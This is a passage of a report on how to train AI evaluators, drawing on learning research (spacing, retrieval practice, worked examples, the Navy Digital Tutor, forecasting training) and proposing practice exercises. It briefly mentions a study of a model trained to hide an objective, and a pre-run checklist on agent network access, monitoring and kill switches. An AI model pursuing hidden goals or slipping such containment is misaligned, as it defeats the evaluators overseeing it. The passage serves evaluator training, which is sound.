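More recent experiments have deliberately varied complexity. Murray taught people invented mathematical procedures built from familiar steps, such as "divide by two", and changed the number of steps. In two experiments, spacing helped about as much with the longer procedures as with the shorter ones. Two further experiments varied how many things people had to keep in mind at once. One of these found no benefit from spacing, perhaps because the categories people were learning interfered with each other, but again there was no sign that complexity changed the effect of spacing. All of these tasks are far smaller than designing a cyber evaluation.

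Whether spacing helps may depend more on what people already know than on how complex the task is. Murray describes experiments by Chen and colleagues in which adults who had never studied calculus learned a rule better with spaced practice, while sixth-formers with a good grounding in calculus gained nothing from it. The rests were only five minutes long, so the effect may have more to do with mental fatigue than with forgetting. *Initial Practice Performance Moderates the Distributed Practice Effect in Complex Procedural Knowledge* (Ruitenburg, Guldemont and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that the effect of spacing depends on how well people do in the first practice. An official new to programming and an experienced engineer might therefore need different timetables for the same module.

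### Trials with surgeons

Surgical training is a more realistic test, because trainee surgeons are professionals learning difficult work that combines thought with manual skill. Moulton, Dubrowski and colleagues (2006), in *Teaching Surgical Skills*, ran a randomised trial in which 38 junior surgeons learned to join very small blood vessels under a microscope. Half did four training sessions in one day, and the other half did the same four sessions, one a week. Both groups had 155 minutes of hands-on practice and similar help from experts. They started by stitching a slit in a rubber drain, then joined plastic tubes and later turkey arteries.

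The two groups were about equally good at the end of training, but a month after their last session the weekly group did better on the same stitching exercise. They were faster, used fewer hand movements and got better overall ratings from experts who did not know which group each surgeon was in. Everyone then joined the main artery of a live, anaesthetised rat, which tested transfer because nobody had practised on living tissue. The weekly group did better on every expert rating. Three of the 19 surgeons in the one-day group tore the vessel beyond repair, compared with none of the 19 in the weekly group, although this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.07).

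However, the groups did equally well at one month on a detailed checklist and on the quality of the finished stitches. In the rat operation, they did not differ in speed, hand movements, bleeding or whether blood could flow through the repaired vessel. Still, the trial comes closer than any other study in this literature to testing what a government cares about, which is whether people can do a harder version of the job some time after the course.

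It also shows that a test at the end of a course could easily mislead the organisers. An instructor who tested both groups on the last afternoon would have concluded that the timetable made no difference. Trainees can also misjudge their own learning. In a study of 11- and 12-year-olds that Murray describes, pupils who had done all their mathematics practice at once overestimated how well they would do on a later test, while pupils who had spaced it out predicted their results more accurately.

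Most other trials in medicine found that some spacing is better than none, but most don't show how much is best. *Surgery and technical skill decay*, a later review, lists multiple studies in which surgeons and students kept their skills better after spaced sessions than after a single sitting. One trial compared four weekly sessions with four monthly ones and found no difference. The groups in all these studies had only 9 to 24 people each, so a trial could easily miss a moderate benefit or find a large one by chance.

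Several trials have found little or no benefit from spacing practice. Bjerrum, Eika and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed practice. The more the merrier?*, had 20 doctors practise examining the lungs on a simulator, either in several sessions on one day or in weekly sessions. The groups improved at about the same rate on almost every measure, including a test four weeks later. Tang, Østdal and colleagues (2023), in *No difference between using short and long intervals*, found that interval length made no difference in a randomised trial of keyhole surgery training. In *Spaced Digital Education for Health Professionals*, a meta-analysis, two simulation trials together showed a very large benefit of 1.24 standard deviations, but a trial with maternal and newborn health workers found no clear benefit. Nor did a trial that measured whether junior doctors followed safety procedures while inserting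 a line into a vein (0.34, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.73). That task is perhaps the closest to an evaluator's containment checks, and its result is compatible with anything from no effect to a fairly large one.

### Spacing inside a real course

The statistical side of evaluation is closer to mathematics than to surgery, and researchers have tested spacing in ordinary mathematics courses. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found an average benefit from spacing of 0.28 standard deviations across 27 studies (confidence interval 0.19 to 0.38). The benefit was 0.43 when researchers taught a single skill by itself and 0.24 when they built spacing into a whole course, though this difference could be due to chance.

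In the course studies, teachers usually held back some of the homework or quiz problems on a topic and mixed them into later weeks, instead of setting them all in the week they taught it. This is realistic, but it makes the effect of spacing hard to isolate, because students also had to work out which method each problem called for, which is useful practice in itself. Some students could probably look up earlier answers, so they would have had less to recall. The most common delay before the final exam was five weeks, so these studies can't show what happens after six months. The benefit could well be larger by then. In an experiment Murray describes, which used probability-style counting problems, spacing made no significant difference after one week but a large one after four.

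A benefit of 0.24 standard deviations means that the average student in the spaced version of a course would outscore about 59% of students in the ordinary version. That is modest, but it comes from just setting the same problems in a different order. *The Distributed Practice Effect on Classroom Learning* (Mawson and Kang, 2025) reports somewhat more favourable results from classroom studies of many subjects, with a moderate benefit across 22 reports and more than 3,000 learners. An improvement of between a quarter and a half of a standard deviation seems a fair guess for evaluators learning statistics and similar material. There is no comparable evidence for judgement, such as deciding whether an agent cheated.

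### Bootcamps are not always massed, and long courses are not always spaced

"Massed" has a much narrower meaning in these experiments than in an argument about bootcamps, so the results do not show that part-time programmes are better. In the 2006 review by Cepeda and colleagues, practice counted as massed only if less than a second separated one presentation of an item from the next. For Donovan and Radosevich it meant working without a rest, and for Moulton and colleagues it meant four sessions in a day. None of them compared spaced practice with five weeks of full-time study, and a course of that length has room for a lot of spacing.

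If trainees build their first sandbox on the third day of a five-week bootcamp and another in the last week, the gap is about four weeks, which is close to the best gap in the 2008 experiment for remembering something a year later. A two-week bootcamp allows a gap of at most 12 days, which suits someone who will start work in two or three months. Bootcamps leave no time to return to what they teach at the end, but a review day a month after the course could partly solve this problem.

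A long course provides spaced practice only if it returns to the same material. Richard Reznick, who worked on the surgical trial, described a course at his own hospital that didn't do this when he presented the trial to other surgeons. Junior surgeons came to the skills laboratory every week for four weeks, but they learned a technique on the bowel one week and a technique on a different organ the next, so they practised each skill only once. He called these "one-off" sessions and said the hospital was looking at redesigning the curriculum.

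Trainees can revisit the same material through different exercises. The surgeons practised one skill on rubber, plastic and turkey, and the group that trained weekly did better when tested on a rat. An evaluation course could similarly give trainees a short transcript to judge every week, each from a different kind of test, instead of putting all the transcripts into one module. Both bootcamps and part-time programmes can do this. Part-time programmes can use longer gaps, but the organisers still have to plan the repetition.

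## Learning by recalling and being tested

What trainees do in a review session matters, and so does its timing. A trainee who returns to containment after three weeks could reread the notes, or could put them away, write down everything they remember and then check it. Retrieval practice is psychologists' term for learning by recalling material instead of rereading it, and the testing effect is their term for the resulting benefit. The "tests" are exercises that nobody has to pass, unlike certification exams. There is strong evidence that retrieval practice helps people remember facts and ideas, but weaker evidence that it helps them solve new problems, which is most of an evaluator's job.

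### Rereading wins for five minutes

Roediger and Karpicke ran the best-known experiments, reported in *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). They had 120 students read two short passages, one about the sun and one about sea otters, for seven minutes each. The students then spent another seven minutes on each passage, rereading one and writing down as much as they could remember of the other. Nobody told them what they had missed.

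In a final test five minutes later, students recalled 81% of the passage they had reread and 75% of the one they had practised recalling. After two days the order had reversed, with 54% for rereading and 68% for recall. After a week, the figures were 42% and 56%.

In a second experiment, 180 students worked through four periods of reading or recall:

| What students did | Times they read the passage | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
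|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four periods | 14.2 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 71% | 61% |

The recall periods lasted ten minutes and the reading periods five, so extra time may explain some of the advantage in this experiment. The same reversal appeared in the first experiment, where both methods had equal time.

Before the final test, students rated how well they expected to remember the passage in a week. The group that only reread was the most confident, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.2 and 4.0 for the other two groups, but it remembered the least. Trainees left to revise as they like may therefore choose to reread their notes, and their results on a quiz that same afternoon would seem to support that choice.

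### Why recall helps, and what feedback adds

Rereading takes people back over all the material, while recall takes them back over only what they can remember, so recall must do something to memory that rereading doesn't. Psychologists disagree about what that is. In the review chapter *Retrieval-based learning* (2025), Karpicke favours a version of the context explanation for spacing, in which each act of recall adds cues from the present situation to the original ones. Another theory is that searching for an answer brings related ideas to mind, which become extra cues for recalling it later. The meta-analysis *The effect of testing versus restudy on retention* found only limited support for that theory.

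A simpler explanation is that people get better at what they practise. An evaluator on a live run has to recall the right check, and rereading gives no practice at that. This probably explains part of the effect. Practice tests help somewhat more when the final test has the same format, but they still help when the format differs.

Tests also have indirect benefits. They show people what they don't know, so they can spend their study time on it, and they can help people learn the material that follows. *A Special Issue Introduction* describes an experiment in which people watched two 15-minute lecture videos. Those who had to recall the first video before watching the second learned more from the second than a control group did. This benefit alone is probably enough reason for a bootcamp with six hours of teaching a day to use short quizzes between sessions.

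Feedback matters because recall strengthens only what people manage to recall. The students who wrote down 70% of a passage got no help with the other 30%. Someone who remembers a step wrongly may also keep practising the mistake. The feedback has to include the right answer, since telling people only that they were wrong is often no better than giving no feedback.

On average, however, feedback adds surprisingly little. In a meta-analysis, *Rethinking the Use of Tests* (2017), Adesope, Trevisan and Sundararajan found a benefit from practice tests of 0.63 standard deviations with feedback and 0.60 without. This may be partly because people in many experiments already got most answers right. In *Testing improves long-term retention in a simulated classroom setting*, Butler and Roediger gave people the correct answers to half of their practice questions on three lectures, then tested them a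 month later. The feedback made no difference, and Adesope and colleagues suggest this was because people had done so well in practice. Evaluators learning unfamiliar material will make more mistakes, and a confident mistake about an agent's network access could harm someone, so it would be unwise to leave feedback out of their training because of that average.

### How large the benefit is

Adesope and colleagues combined 272 effects from 118 articles. Practice tests raised final-test scores by 0.51 standard deviations compared with rereading and similar study, and by 0.93 compared with doing nothing or something unrelated. The lower figure is more relevant to a course organiser, because trainees who aren't taking a quiz would normally be studying another way. The effect was about the same in classrooms (0.67) as in laboratories (0.62). It was larger when the final test came one to six days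 after practice (0.82) than on the same day (0.56), and it was still 0.69 after one to six weeks. The review gives no separate estimate for longer waits. All but one of the studies had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, which are more likely to publish positive results, so the true averages may be lower.

Most of these experiments used the same questions in practice and in the final test. Evaluators need to apply what they learn to new problems, and *Transfer of Test-Enhanced Learning* (Pan and Rickard, 2018) covers only experiments in which the final questions differed from the practice ones. Across 192 effects from 122 experiments, practice tests beat restudying by 0.40 standard deviations. The benefit was 0.32 for questions that asked people to apply what they had learned or draw inferences from it. For material that people had studied but not practised recalling, it was 0.16, which could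 be due to chance. A quiz on sandboxes is therefore unlikely to help trainees remember much more about statistics.

Pan and Rickard found that transfer was greater under three conditions:

- The answer stays the same although the question changes. They give the example of someone who learns that a consistent measurement is "reliable", and later has to say what is missing from a scale that gives a different weight for the same stone each time.
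- The practice goes beyond a one-word answer. Trainees might explain their answer in their own words, or get feedback that covers the reasoning.
- People get most of the practice questions right.

The predicted benefit was 0.90 with all three conditions at their most favourable and about zero with none of them. After a correction for unpublished results, the predictions ranged from −0.21 to 0.58. These are comparisons between studies, so other differences may explain some of the gap, but each condition takes little effort to build into an exercise.

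Two newer reviews found smaller benefits. Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues (2026), in *Testing frequency and student achievement*, reviewed trials in ordinary schools and left out laboratory experiments. Compared with no practice tests, practice tests improved achievement by 0.22 standard deviations in studies that compared different pupils, and by 0.46 in studies that compared the same pupils with and without tests. In mathematics, Murray and colleagues found an average benefit of 0.18 over restudying, but this came from only seven studies and the confidence interval included zero. For the statistical part of an evaluator's training, the evidence for spacing is therefore stronger than the evidence for recall.

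### A trial with 26,258 doctors

None of this shows what happens to working professionals over a year or more. A trial run through the American Board of Family Medicine, which certifies family doctors, comes much closer. The board offers doctors a quarterly self-assessment in which they answer questions and rate their confidence in each answer. *Spaced Repetition in a Cohort of Practicing Physicians* (Price, Wang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the plan for the trial, and *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2025) gives the results.

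The researchers randomly assigned 26,258 family doctors and trainees to a control group or to one of five repetition schemes, which ran from January 2021 to March 2022. Doctors in the schemes saw six of their earlier questions again, either once or twice. The software gave priority to questions they had answered wrongly but confidently, then to those they had answered wrongly with less confidence. The researchers measured learning in the next quarter. A year after that, everyone answered rewritten versions of six original questions.

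| Times the doctors saw the questions again | Correct on repeated questions, 2022 | Correct on rewritten questions, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Once | 51.8% | 55.7% |
| Twice | 62.2% | 60.1% |

Across all five schemes, doctors got 58% of the repeated questions right, compared with 43% in the control group (*d* = 0.62). On the rewritten questions, they got 58% right, compared with 52% (*d* = 0.26). Doctors who had two repetitions scored 0.43 standard deviations higher than those who had one on the repeated questions, and 0.20 higher on the rewritten ones. The second repetition added at least as much as the first on both measures. Among doctors with the same number of repetitions, scores did not differ meaningfully between schemes.

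The smaller result matters more for evaluators, because they rarely meet the same case twice. A doctor can get a repeated question right by remembering the answer, without understanding it any better. The rewritten questions tested whether doctors could use the knowledge in a new form, at least a year after they last saw the originals. Repetition still helped, but by only six percentage points, or about a third of a question out of six. Some of the fall from 15 points to six must be ordinary forgetting over that time, and the trial can't separate this from the difficulty of transfer. But each doctor had revisited only six questions, which is very little work for an effect that lasted a year.

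The trial compared repetition with no repetition, so it supports a basic claim: professionals who return to a few of their own mistakes do better later than those who don't. It doesn't show that spaced repetition is better than going over the same questions several times in an afternoon, because no group did that. It also doesn't show that answering questions is better than rereading the material, because the control group did neither.

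A related analysis, Almanac's *Spaced Repetition Enhances Self-Rated Learning Confidence* (2025), covered 16,751 doctors in the same programme. Their confidence rose moderately after one repetition and a good deal after two, but rose less when the repeated question had been reworded. The researchers looked mainly at questions that doctors got wrong at first and right later, so the extra confidence was mostly justified. For the same reason, the analysis can't rule out that repetition also made doctors surer of answers that were still wrong.

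### Does it work for complicated material?

The main objection to using these findings for evaluators came from Van Gog and Sweller in 2015. They argued that the testing effect weakens or disappears as the material gets more complex. They defined complexity as element interactivity, meaning how many interdependent parts of a task a person has to keep in mind at once. In an example from Dietrichson and colleagues, people can learn a list of definitions one at a time, but to solve *a*/*b* = *c* for *a* they have to think about all the terms together. Beginners who try to solve such a problem from memory may have no attention left for understanding how the steps fit together. They might learn more from a worked example, which shows every step of the solution.

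Karpicke and Aue replied the same year that retrieval practice does help with complex material. They objected that element interactivity had no clear measure, so it was hard to say which materials counted as complex. In 2025 Karpicke still held that recall improves learning of complex educational material. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* supports this, citing benefits for subjects such as physiology and how cells produce energy.

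Much of the favourable evidence comes from people learning and explaining complicated texts, while much of the unfavourable evidence comes from people learning to solve multi-step problems. Pan and Rickard's figures for problem-solving are split in the same way. Practice tests improved later performance on medical cases by about 0.6 standard deviations, but by a negligible 0.045 in studies with worked examples.

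The medical result may not carry over to evaluators, even though their work resembles diagnosis, because the new medical cases were very similar to the ones people had practised. In one study, medical students practised resuscitation and then used the same procedures on patients of a different age or with different symptoms. In one of the studies with worked examples, by contrast, students learned to find a single fault in an electrical circuit, and some of the later problems had two. The difference between 0.6 and zero may therefore reflect how much the new problems differed from the practised ones, as much as how complex the task was.

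Dietrichson and colleagues found signs that practice tests helped pupils less when the material was complex, and when the tests were compared with more active lessons. They describe this analysis as exploratory, and it concerns schoolchildren.

The dispute doesn't weaken the case for recall when trainees need to remember something, including the explanation of a difficult idea. But it leaves little reason to make beginners solve multi-step problems from memory before they have seen them solved. Complexity also depends on the learner. To an engineer who has calculated hundreds of confidence intervals, the formula is a single step, but an official new to statistics has to keep track of the proportion, the sample size and the square root. The official should probably study several solved problems first and switch to recall after getting most of the steps right, while the engineer could start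 from memory on the first day. This fits the finding that transfer is greater when people do well during practice.

### Three exercises for evaluators

Nobody seems to have tested retrieval practice on AI evaluators. The exercises below apply the general findings to their work. Each takes about 15 minutes, so a bootcamp or an evening course could use them and repeat them some weeks later.

The first exercise asks trainees to recall a checklist:

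> You are about to start a cyber evaluation of an AI agent. Put your notes away. Write down everything you would check before starting the run, and give a reason for each check.

The instructor then hands out a model answer. Based on the incident of summer 2026, it might read:

1. Does this task need internet access, and has someone justified it for this particular model?
2. What can the test machine reach?
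3. Do the instructions tell the agent to leave real people and organisations alone?
4. Has someone confirmed that the task is solvable by the intended route?
5. Who or what is monitoring the run while it happens?
6. Who can stop every run at once, and how?
7. Have earlier agents left behind accounts or messages that this one could find?

Trainees mark what they missed and try the whole list again at a later session. Having to give reasons makes them do more than recite, which should help them apply what they learned to new problems.

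This exercise trains people to remember the checks and what they are for. It can't teach them whether a given agent should have internet access, or alert them to a danger that isn't on the list. It also shouldn't replace the written checklist, which evaluators should keep open during a real run. Knowing the list by heart helps mainly when a decision comes up away from the checklist, such as when a colleague asks halfway through a run to have one more website unblocked.

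In the second exercise, trainees diagnose a flawed result from memory:

> A colleague gave models A and B 50 hacking tasks each, chosen at random from a large stock. A solved 30 and B solved 24. In five of its successes, A found the answer in a backup file that the task's author had forgotten to delete. In eight of B's failures, a software tool crashed before B could do anything. The draft report concludes that A is better at hacking. Without notes, list what is wrong with this conclusion and write a better one.

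The five shortcuts and eight crashes don't show what the models can do. Without them, A solved 25 of 45 tasks (56%) and B solved 24 of 42 (57%), so A's lead disappears. The original lead was weak evidence anyway, because the 12-percentage-point gap had a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 31. A better conclusion would be that the test found no clear difference and that the colleague should fix and repeat the 13 faulty runs.

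The case gives trainees practice in remembering which faults to look for when nobody has named them. But the evidence takes up only two sentences, whereas on the job they would have to find the backup file in a long transcript. Trainees also know that an exercise like this must contain a mistake. Instructors can partly solve that by including some results without mistakes.

In the third exercise, trainees choose a statistical test for a new case. They should already have studied solved examples of several tests, including one for comparing two separate samples and one for comparing results on the same questions.

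> You gave an old model and a new model the same 200 chemistry questions. Both models were right on 95 questions, both were wrong on 70, only the new model was right on 25, and only the old model was right on 10. Which statistical test would you use to find out whether the new model is better, and why?

The new model scored 60% and the old one 52.5%. Both models answered the same questions, so the right choice is McNemar's test, which uses only the 35 questions on which they differed. If the models were equally good, each should win about half of those. The new model won 25 and the old one 10. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance less than 2% of the time, so there is good evidence that the new model did better. Many trainees will instead use a test that treats the scores as two separate samples, because the problem looks like the hacking case. That test gives a *p*-value of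 about 0.13, which means that a gap this large would be fairly common even if the models were equally good.

To get this right, trainees have to ignore the subject matter and notice how the colleague or developer collected the data. According to *Far transfer of retrieval-practice benefits*, recall helps people with quite different problems because they learn a rule. The rule here is to ask whether the two sets of scores come from the same questions. Instructors could set the next case in another field, such as fraud or biology, and keep McNemar's test as the answer. They should then add cases that need a different test, or trainees will learn to write "McNemar" every time.

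The exercise can't teach trainees to judge whether 200 chemistry questions provide any evidence about the threat, or whether a gain of 7.5 points should worry a minister. Those judgements depend on the details of a whole evaluation, and a half-page question leaves out nearly all of them.

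## Practice on realistic cases with feedback

Besides taking quizzes, trainees need to practise on cases as messy as those they will meet at work, and to find out how well they did. Beginners who get such a case on the first day will probably flounder, so the order of practice matters, and the research on it is fairly good. Feedback is harder to arrange, because evaluators often can't find out whether their conclusion about a model was right.

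### Solved examples first, then less help

According to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed in the 1980s, beginners may have too little attention to spare for solving problems from memory. A beginner with a flawed evaluation report has to remember what the test measured, think of possible faults and search for signs of each one, which leaves little attention for learning how a fault leads to a wrong conclusion. A worked example removes the need to search. In a 2023 meta-analysis of mathematics learning, Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples improved performance by about 0.48 standard deviations.

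Instructors can then take the help away gradually. The first transcript a trainee studies might come with notes showing where the agent cheated, why it counts as cheating and what the corrected score should be. For the second, the trainee works out the corrected score. For the third, they also explain why the agent's behaviour counts as cheating, and for the fourth they get only the transcript.

Help that is useful to beginners can hinder experts, which psychologists call the expertise reversal effect. An engineer who recognises a broken scoring program at a glance still has to read any explanation provided and fit it to their own way of thinking. A 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff and colleagues found that beginners learned about half a standard deviation more with a lot of help than with little, while people who already knew the subject learned about 0.4 standard deviations more with little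 help. A short test before each module would sort people better than their job titles, because an engineer can be an expert in statistics and a beginner at threat modelling.

Critics of the theory point out that mental load is hard to measure, so almost any result can be explained afterwards as too much load or too little. There is also evidence for letting people try a problem before teaching them how to solve it. Sinha and Kapur (2021) combined experiments on this approach, known as "productive failure", and found an average benefit of 0.36 over teaching first. The benefit was mainly in understanding ideas and applying them to new problems, and everyone still got the lesson after struggling. A sensible compromise is to give trainees ten minutes with a flawed report before showing them the solved version, since a whole day of struggling would be hard to justify.

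### Mixed problems and whole tasks

Courses usually teach one type of problem at a time, so trainees always know which method to use. Interleaving mixes the types, so trainees have to choose the method themselves. Rohrer and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial with 54 seventh-grade mathematics classes, published in 2020. On an unexpected test a month after the last practice, pupils who had done mixed problems got 61% right, compared with 38% for pupils who had done mostly one type at a time. Some of the benefit is probably due to spacing, because mixing also spreads out the practice on each type. The mixed assignments also took pupils longer.

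An evaluator has to make this kind of choice whenever a model gets a surprisingly low score. The model may be weak, a tool may have crashed, the scoring may be wrong or the instructions may be misleading. A module called "scoring errors" gives away the answer, so once trainees have seen each fault on its own, the instructor should mix the faults.

Trainees also need practice on whole tasks. Someone can learn to write a rubric, build a sandbox and calculate a confidence interval in separate modules without seeing how a choice in one limits the others. Jeroen van Merriënboer, who has written widely on training for complex skills, recommends using complete tasks from the start and making the early ones simple. For evaluators, that could mean running a five-question test of a small model on the first day, from defining the threat to writing a one-page report. Most studies of this approach compare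 packages of teaching methods, so it isn't clear how much the whole tasks contribute.

### What feedback has to do

Experience alone doesn't reliably produce good judgement. In the 1990s Anders Ericsson introduced the term *deliberate practice* for exercises that a teacher designs to fix a particular weakness, with feedback and repetition. A course should provide this kind of practice, but researchers disagree about how much it matters. Macnamara and colleagues (2014) found that the amount of deliberate practice explained 26% of the differences in performance in games such as chess and less than 1% in professions. Measuring performance is harder in professions, which may account for part of that gap.

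Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about whether to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed that it can be trusted only if the work contains regular patterns and people have the chance to learn them through feedback. An evaluator who never hears about their mistakes could grow more confident for years without getting better.

Kluger and DeNisi's 1996 meta-analysis found that feedback improved performance by an average of 0.41 standard deviations, but made it worse in over a third of cases. They argued that feedback works less well when it draws attention to the person and away from the task. A comment such as "You counted run 14 as a failure, but the tool crashed before the agent's first command" shows a trainee what to look for next time, whereas "You need to be more careful" gives them nothing to act on. Specific feedback is most useful while the trainee still remembers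 why they made the decision.

### A digital tutor for Navy technicians

The most striking results for this kind of training come from the Digital Tutor, software that taught newly recruited US sailors to look after ships' computer networks. It was funded by DARPA, the American military's research agency. *Accelerating Development of Expertise* (Fletcher and Morrison, 2014) describes how the developers auditioned experts in half-hour tutoring sessions and chose 24, who then taught 15 sailors, mostly one to one. The developers built the software from recordings of these lessons.

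The finished course lasted 16 weeks. Sailors spent six hours a day with the software and two in a study hall led by a Navy instructor. The software explained an idea and then set problems on real Navy systems, starting with exercises of a few minutes and building up to open-ended ones of 30 to 40 minutes. Faster learners moved on to harder problems with little or no help.

The software prompted sailors to explain their right answers as well as their wrong ones. If they made a careless mistake with something they had already mastered, it let them carry on until they noticed. It hardly ever gave them the answer. This seems to conflict with the evidence that feedback should include the answer, but sailors repairing an email server can see for themselves whether the email works.

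In March and April 2012 the Institute for Defense Analyses, which was independent of the developer, compared 12 graduates with two other groups of 12. One group had graduated from a 35-week classroom course. The other consisted of technicians with an average of 9.6 years' experience, whom their commands had picked as especially capable. Participants worked in teams of three for two and a half days, fixing faults drawn from about 20,000 requests for help that ships had sent ashore. They also took a written test and did several other exercises.

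| Result | Digital Tutor (16 weeks) | Experienced technicians | Classroom course (35 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults attempted | 140 | 100 | 87 |
| Faults fixed | 104 (74%) | 52 (52%) | 33 (38%) |
| Attempts that left a harmful change behind | 14% | 41% | 33% |
| Average score on the written test (out of about 350) | 272 | 132 | 164 |
| Score on the security exercise | 44% | 69% | 45% |

The harmful-change figures come from an earlier report on the same tests, *DARPA Digital Tutor* (Morrison and Fletcher, 2012). They may matter as much to an evaluation institute as the number of faults fixed, because an evaluator who gets a test running by giving the agent too much access is like a technician who repairs the email but breaks something else.

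### Why the published effect sizes differ

Summaries of this study give very different effect sizes. A conference paper, Fletcher and Casebeer (2014), in *A Digital Tutor for Accelerating Technical Expertise*, adds a third set:

| Publication | Troubleshooting, against technicians | Troubleshooting, against classroom course | Written test, against technicians | Written test, against classroom course |
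|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morrison and Fletcher | 0.85 | 1.13 | 4.30 | 3.38 |
| Fletcher and Casebeer | 0.74 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 4.15 |
| Fletcher and Morrison | 4.19 | 7.98 | 3.11 | 3.54 |

The troubleshooting results hardly changed between publications, but the researchers divided by a different standard deviation. The 2012 report used scores on single faults, which ran from 0 to 5 and varied a lot. The tutored teams averaged 3.78 and the technicians 2.00, with a standard deviation of about 2.09, so the effect was 1.78 ÷ 2.09 = 0.85. The fuller 2014 report used team totals, which vary much less relative to their size because a team's good and bad results partly cancel out. The tutored teams averaged 132.4 points and the technicians 70.0, with a standard deviation of about 12.9. That gives an effect of 4.8, which a correction for small samples reduces to 4.19.

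Both calculations are legitimate, but 7.98 compares the totals of four teams with those of four others, and four teams are too few to estimate a standard deviation well. It doesn't mean that the average tutored sailor was eight standard deviations better than the average classroom graduate. The smaller figures are also flawed because they treat faults handled by the same team as independent. The averages printed in the conference paper imply effects slightly larger than the 0.74 and 1.03 it reports.

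In an earlier test, sailors worked alone, which makes the results easier to compare with other research. Twenty sailors who had finished seven weeks of the Digital Tutor averaged 26.6 points on 15 faults, and 20 graduates of a 19-week classroom course averaged 5.7. The effect size was 1.86, still far above the usual range for training research, so even on a cautious reading the Digital Tutor worked very well.

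### How far the Navy result carries over

The security exercise, the closest to an evaluator's work, was the only one in which the tutored sailors did no better than the classroom graduates. The experienced technicians scored much higher than both, although their lead over the tutored sailors could be due to chance. The Navy had recalled the expert who was supposed to teach security, and last-minute substitutes taught much of it by lecture. Fletcher and Morrison take this as a sign that good tutoring made the rest of the course effective. That is plausible, but security may also depend more on experience.

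Test design may have inflated the results. The Digital Tutor's developer supplied some of the written test questions, although the researchers and the Navy checked them all. Kulik and Fletcher (2016), in *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, reviewed 50 evaluations of tutoring software and found a median benefit of 0.66. The average was 0.73 on tests written locally by researchers or teachers, but only 0.13 on standardised tests. Their review counts the Digital Tutor's tests as local. The troubleshooting exercise is less open to this objection because its faults came from real ships.

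It is also unclear how comparable the two groups of sailors were. Fletcher states in *Adapting Learning with Digital Tutoring* (2018) that the Navy assigned recruits to the two courses at random, but the fuller 2014 report doesn't mention this. The 12 classroom graduates were the first in a class of 30 to pass a certification exam, so they were probably better than average, which makes the tutored sailors' lead more impressive.

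The study doesn't show whether bootcamps are better than part-time programmes, because both courses were full-time and no group learned the same material from the Digital Tutor over a longer period. The tutored sailors also had individual attention, more demanding problems and deeper coverage of fewer objectives, and the study can't separate the effects of these from each other or from the effect of the course's intensity. The tests took place within about a month of graduation, so they don't show how much the sailors would have retained after a six-month wait.

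Cost is the other obstacle. Fletcher and Casebeer put the project at $35.5 million. The Navy trains about 2,000 of these technicians a year, so it could spread that cost over many trainees. For 100 evaluators, it would come to $355,000 each, for material that might be out of date within a year or two. AI tutors may now be much cheaper to build, but their effectiveness would need to be tested separately.

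A version for unemployed veterans gives some further support. Fletcher (2017), in *Digital Tutors Accelerate Acquisition of Technical Expertise*, reports that 97 of the 100 veterans finished the 18-week course and that those who looked for work found jobs averaging $73,000 a year. But there was no comparison group, and the organisers chose the 100 from 837 completed applications.

A course for evaluators can cheaply copy the design, which uses real systems, a large stock of past faults, questions about why a fix worked, and harder cases for people who are ready for them. This effort should go into teaching judgement rather than terminology. In four tutoring systems that Fletcher compared, the average benefit was 0.65 for concepts and 0.08 for basic facts.

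### An hour of training in forecasting

Forecasting resembles evaluation more than network repair does, because forecasters have to judge uncertain questions from incomplete evidence. The Good Judgment Project recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for events such as elections and conflicts, and the researchers randomly assigned some of them to a short training module. The module taught them, among other things, to start from how often similar events had happened, to update their forecasts as news came in and to review their mistakes.

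The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which in its simplest form is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. A forecast of 70% for something that then happens scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and lower scores are better. Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the training took less than an hour and improved scores by 6% to 11% in each of the four years. A 10% improvement would take an average score from 0.20 to 0.18. That improvement is small but remarkable for an hour's work, and it lasted through months of forecasting.

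The trained volunteers kept practising and found out how their forecasts had turned out, so the result doesn't show that the benefit of an hour's teaching would last through months without practice. No one tested whether they also got better at judging other things. But the result is good evidence that people can learn some general habits of judgement quickly. One of these habits, starting from similar past cases, is useful to an evaluator deciding how surprising a score is.

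### When nobody knows the right answer

Forecasters eventually learn what happened, but no event will confirm an evaluator's report that a model can't help an amateur make a weapon. A later team may elicit more capability from the model, though that could take months and the evaluator may never hear about it. Instructors therefore have to create cases with known answers.

The simplest way is to plant faults in an otherwise realistic evaluation, which makes it a seeded case. In the Navy tests, one planted fault was a wrong route in a mail server's network settings, and the team saw only a complaint that Lieutenant Sulu wasn't getting email. The examiners' sheet gave the cause, the preferred repair, the difficulty and the expected time of 30 minutes.

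A more ambitious way is to plant the fault in the model. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to identify it, and three succeeded. Exercises like this are much closer to the real job, but they take more work to prepare, and a model deliberately trained to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one that learned to do so by accident.

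Instructors can also ask for forecasts. Before the class reruns a test with better instructions, each trainee writes down the probability that the model will now solve each task. Comparing these forecasts with the results, and calculating a Brier score, shows whether trainees tend to underestimate models, but not whether the tasks resemble the threat. The best available feedback on that resemblance is usually a discussion with experienced evaluators who have judged the case separately, though they can all make the same mistake.

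### A report with three planted faults

Trainees could get the following case, along with the scoring program and 20 short transcripts, and have 90 minutes to review it:

> We gave the new model one attempt at each of 20 hacking tasks, with the developer's safety filters off. The automatic scorer marked 3 attempts as successful (15%). The model is therefore less capable than earlier models and adds little risk.

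The scorer accepts an answer only if it contains nothing else. In five of the transcripts, the agent found the right answer but wrote it in a full sentence, so the scorer marked it wrong. The report also has no baseline, and one attempt per task is too few. Trainees get one point for each cell of this table:

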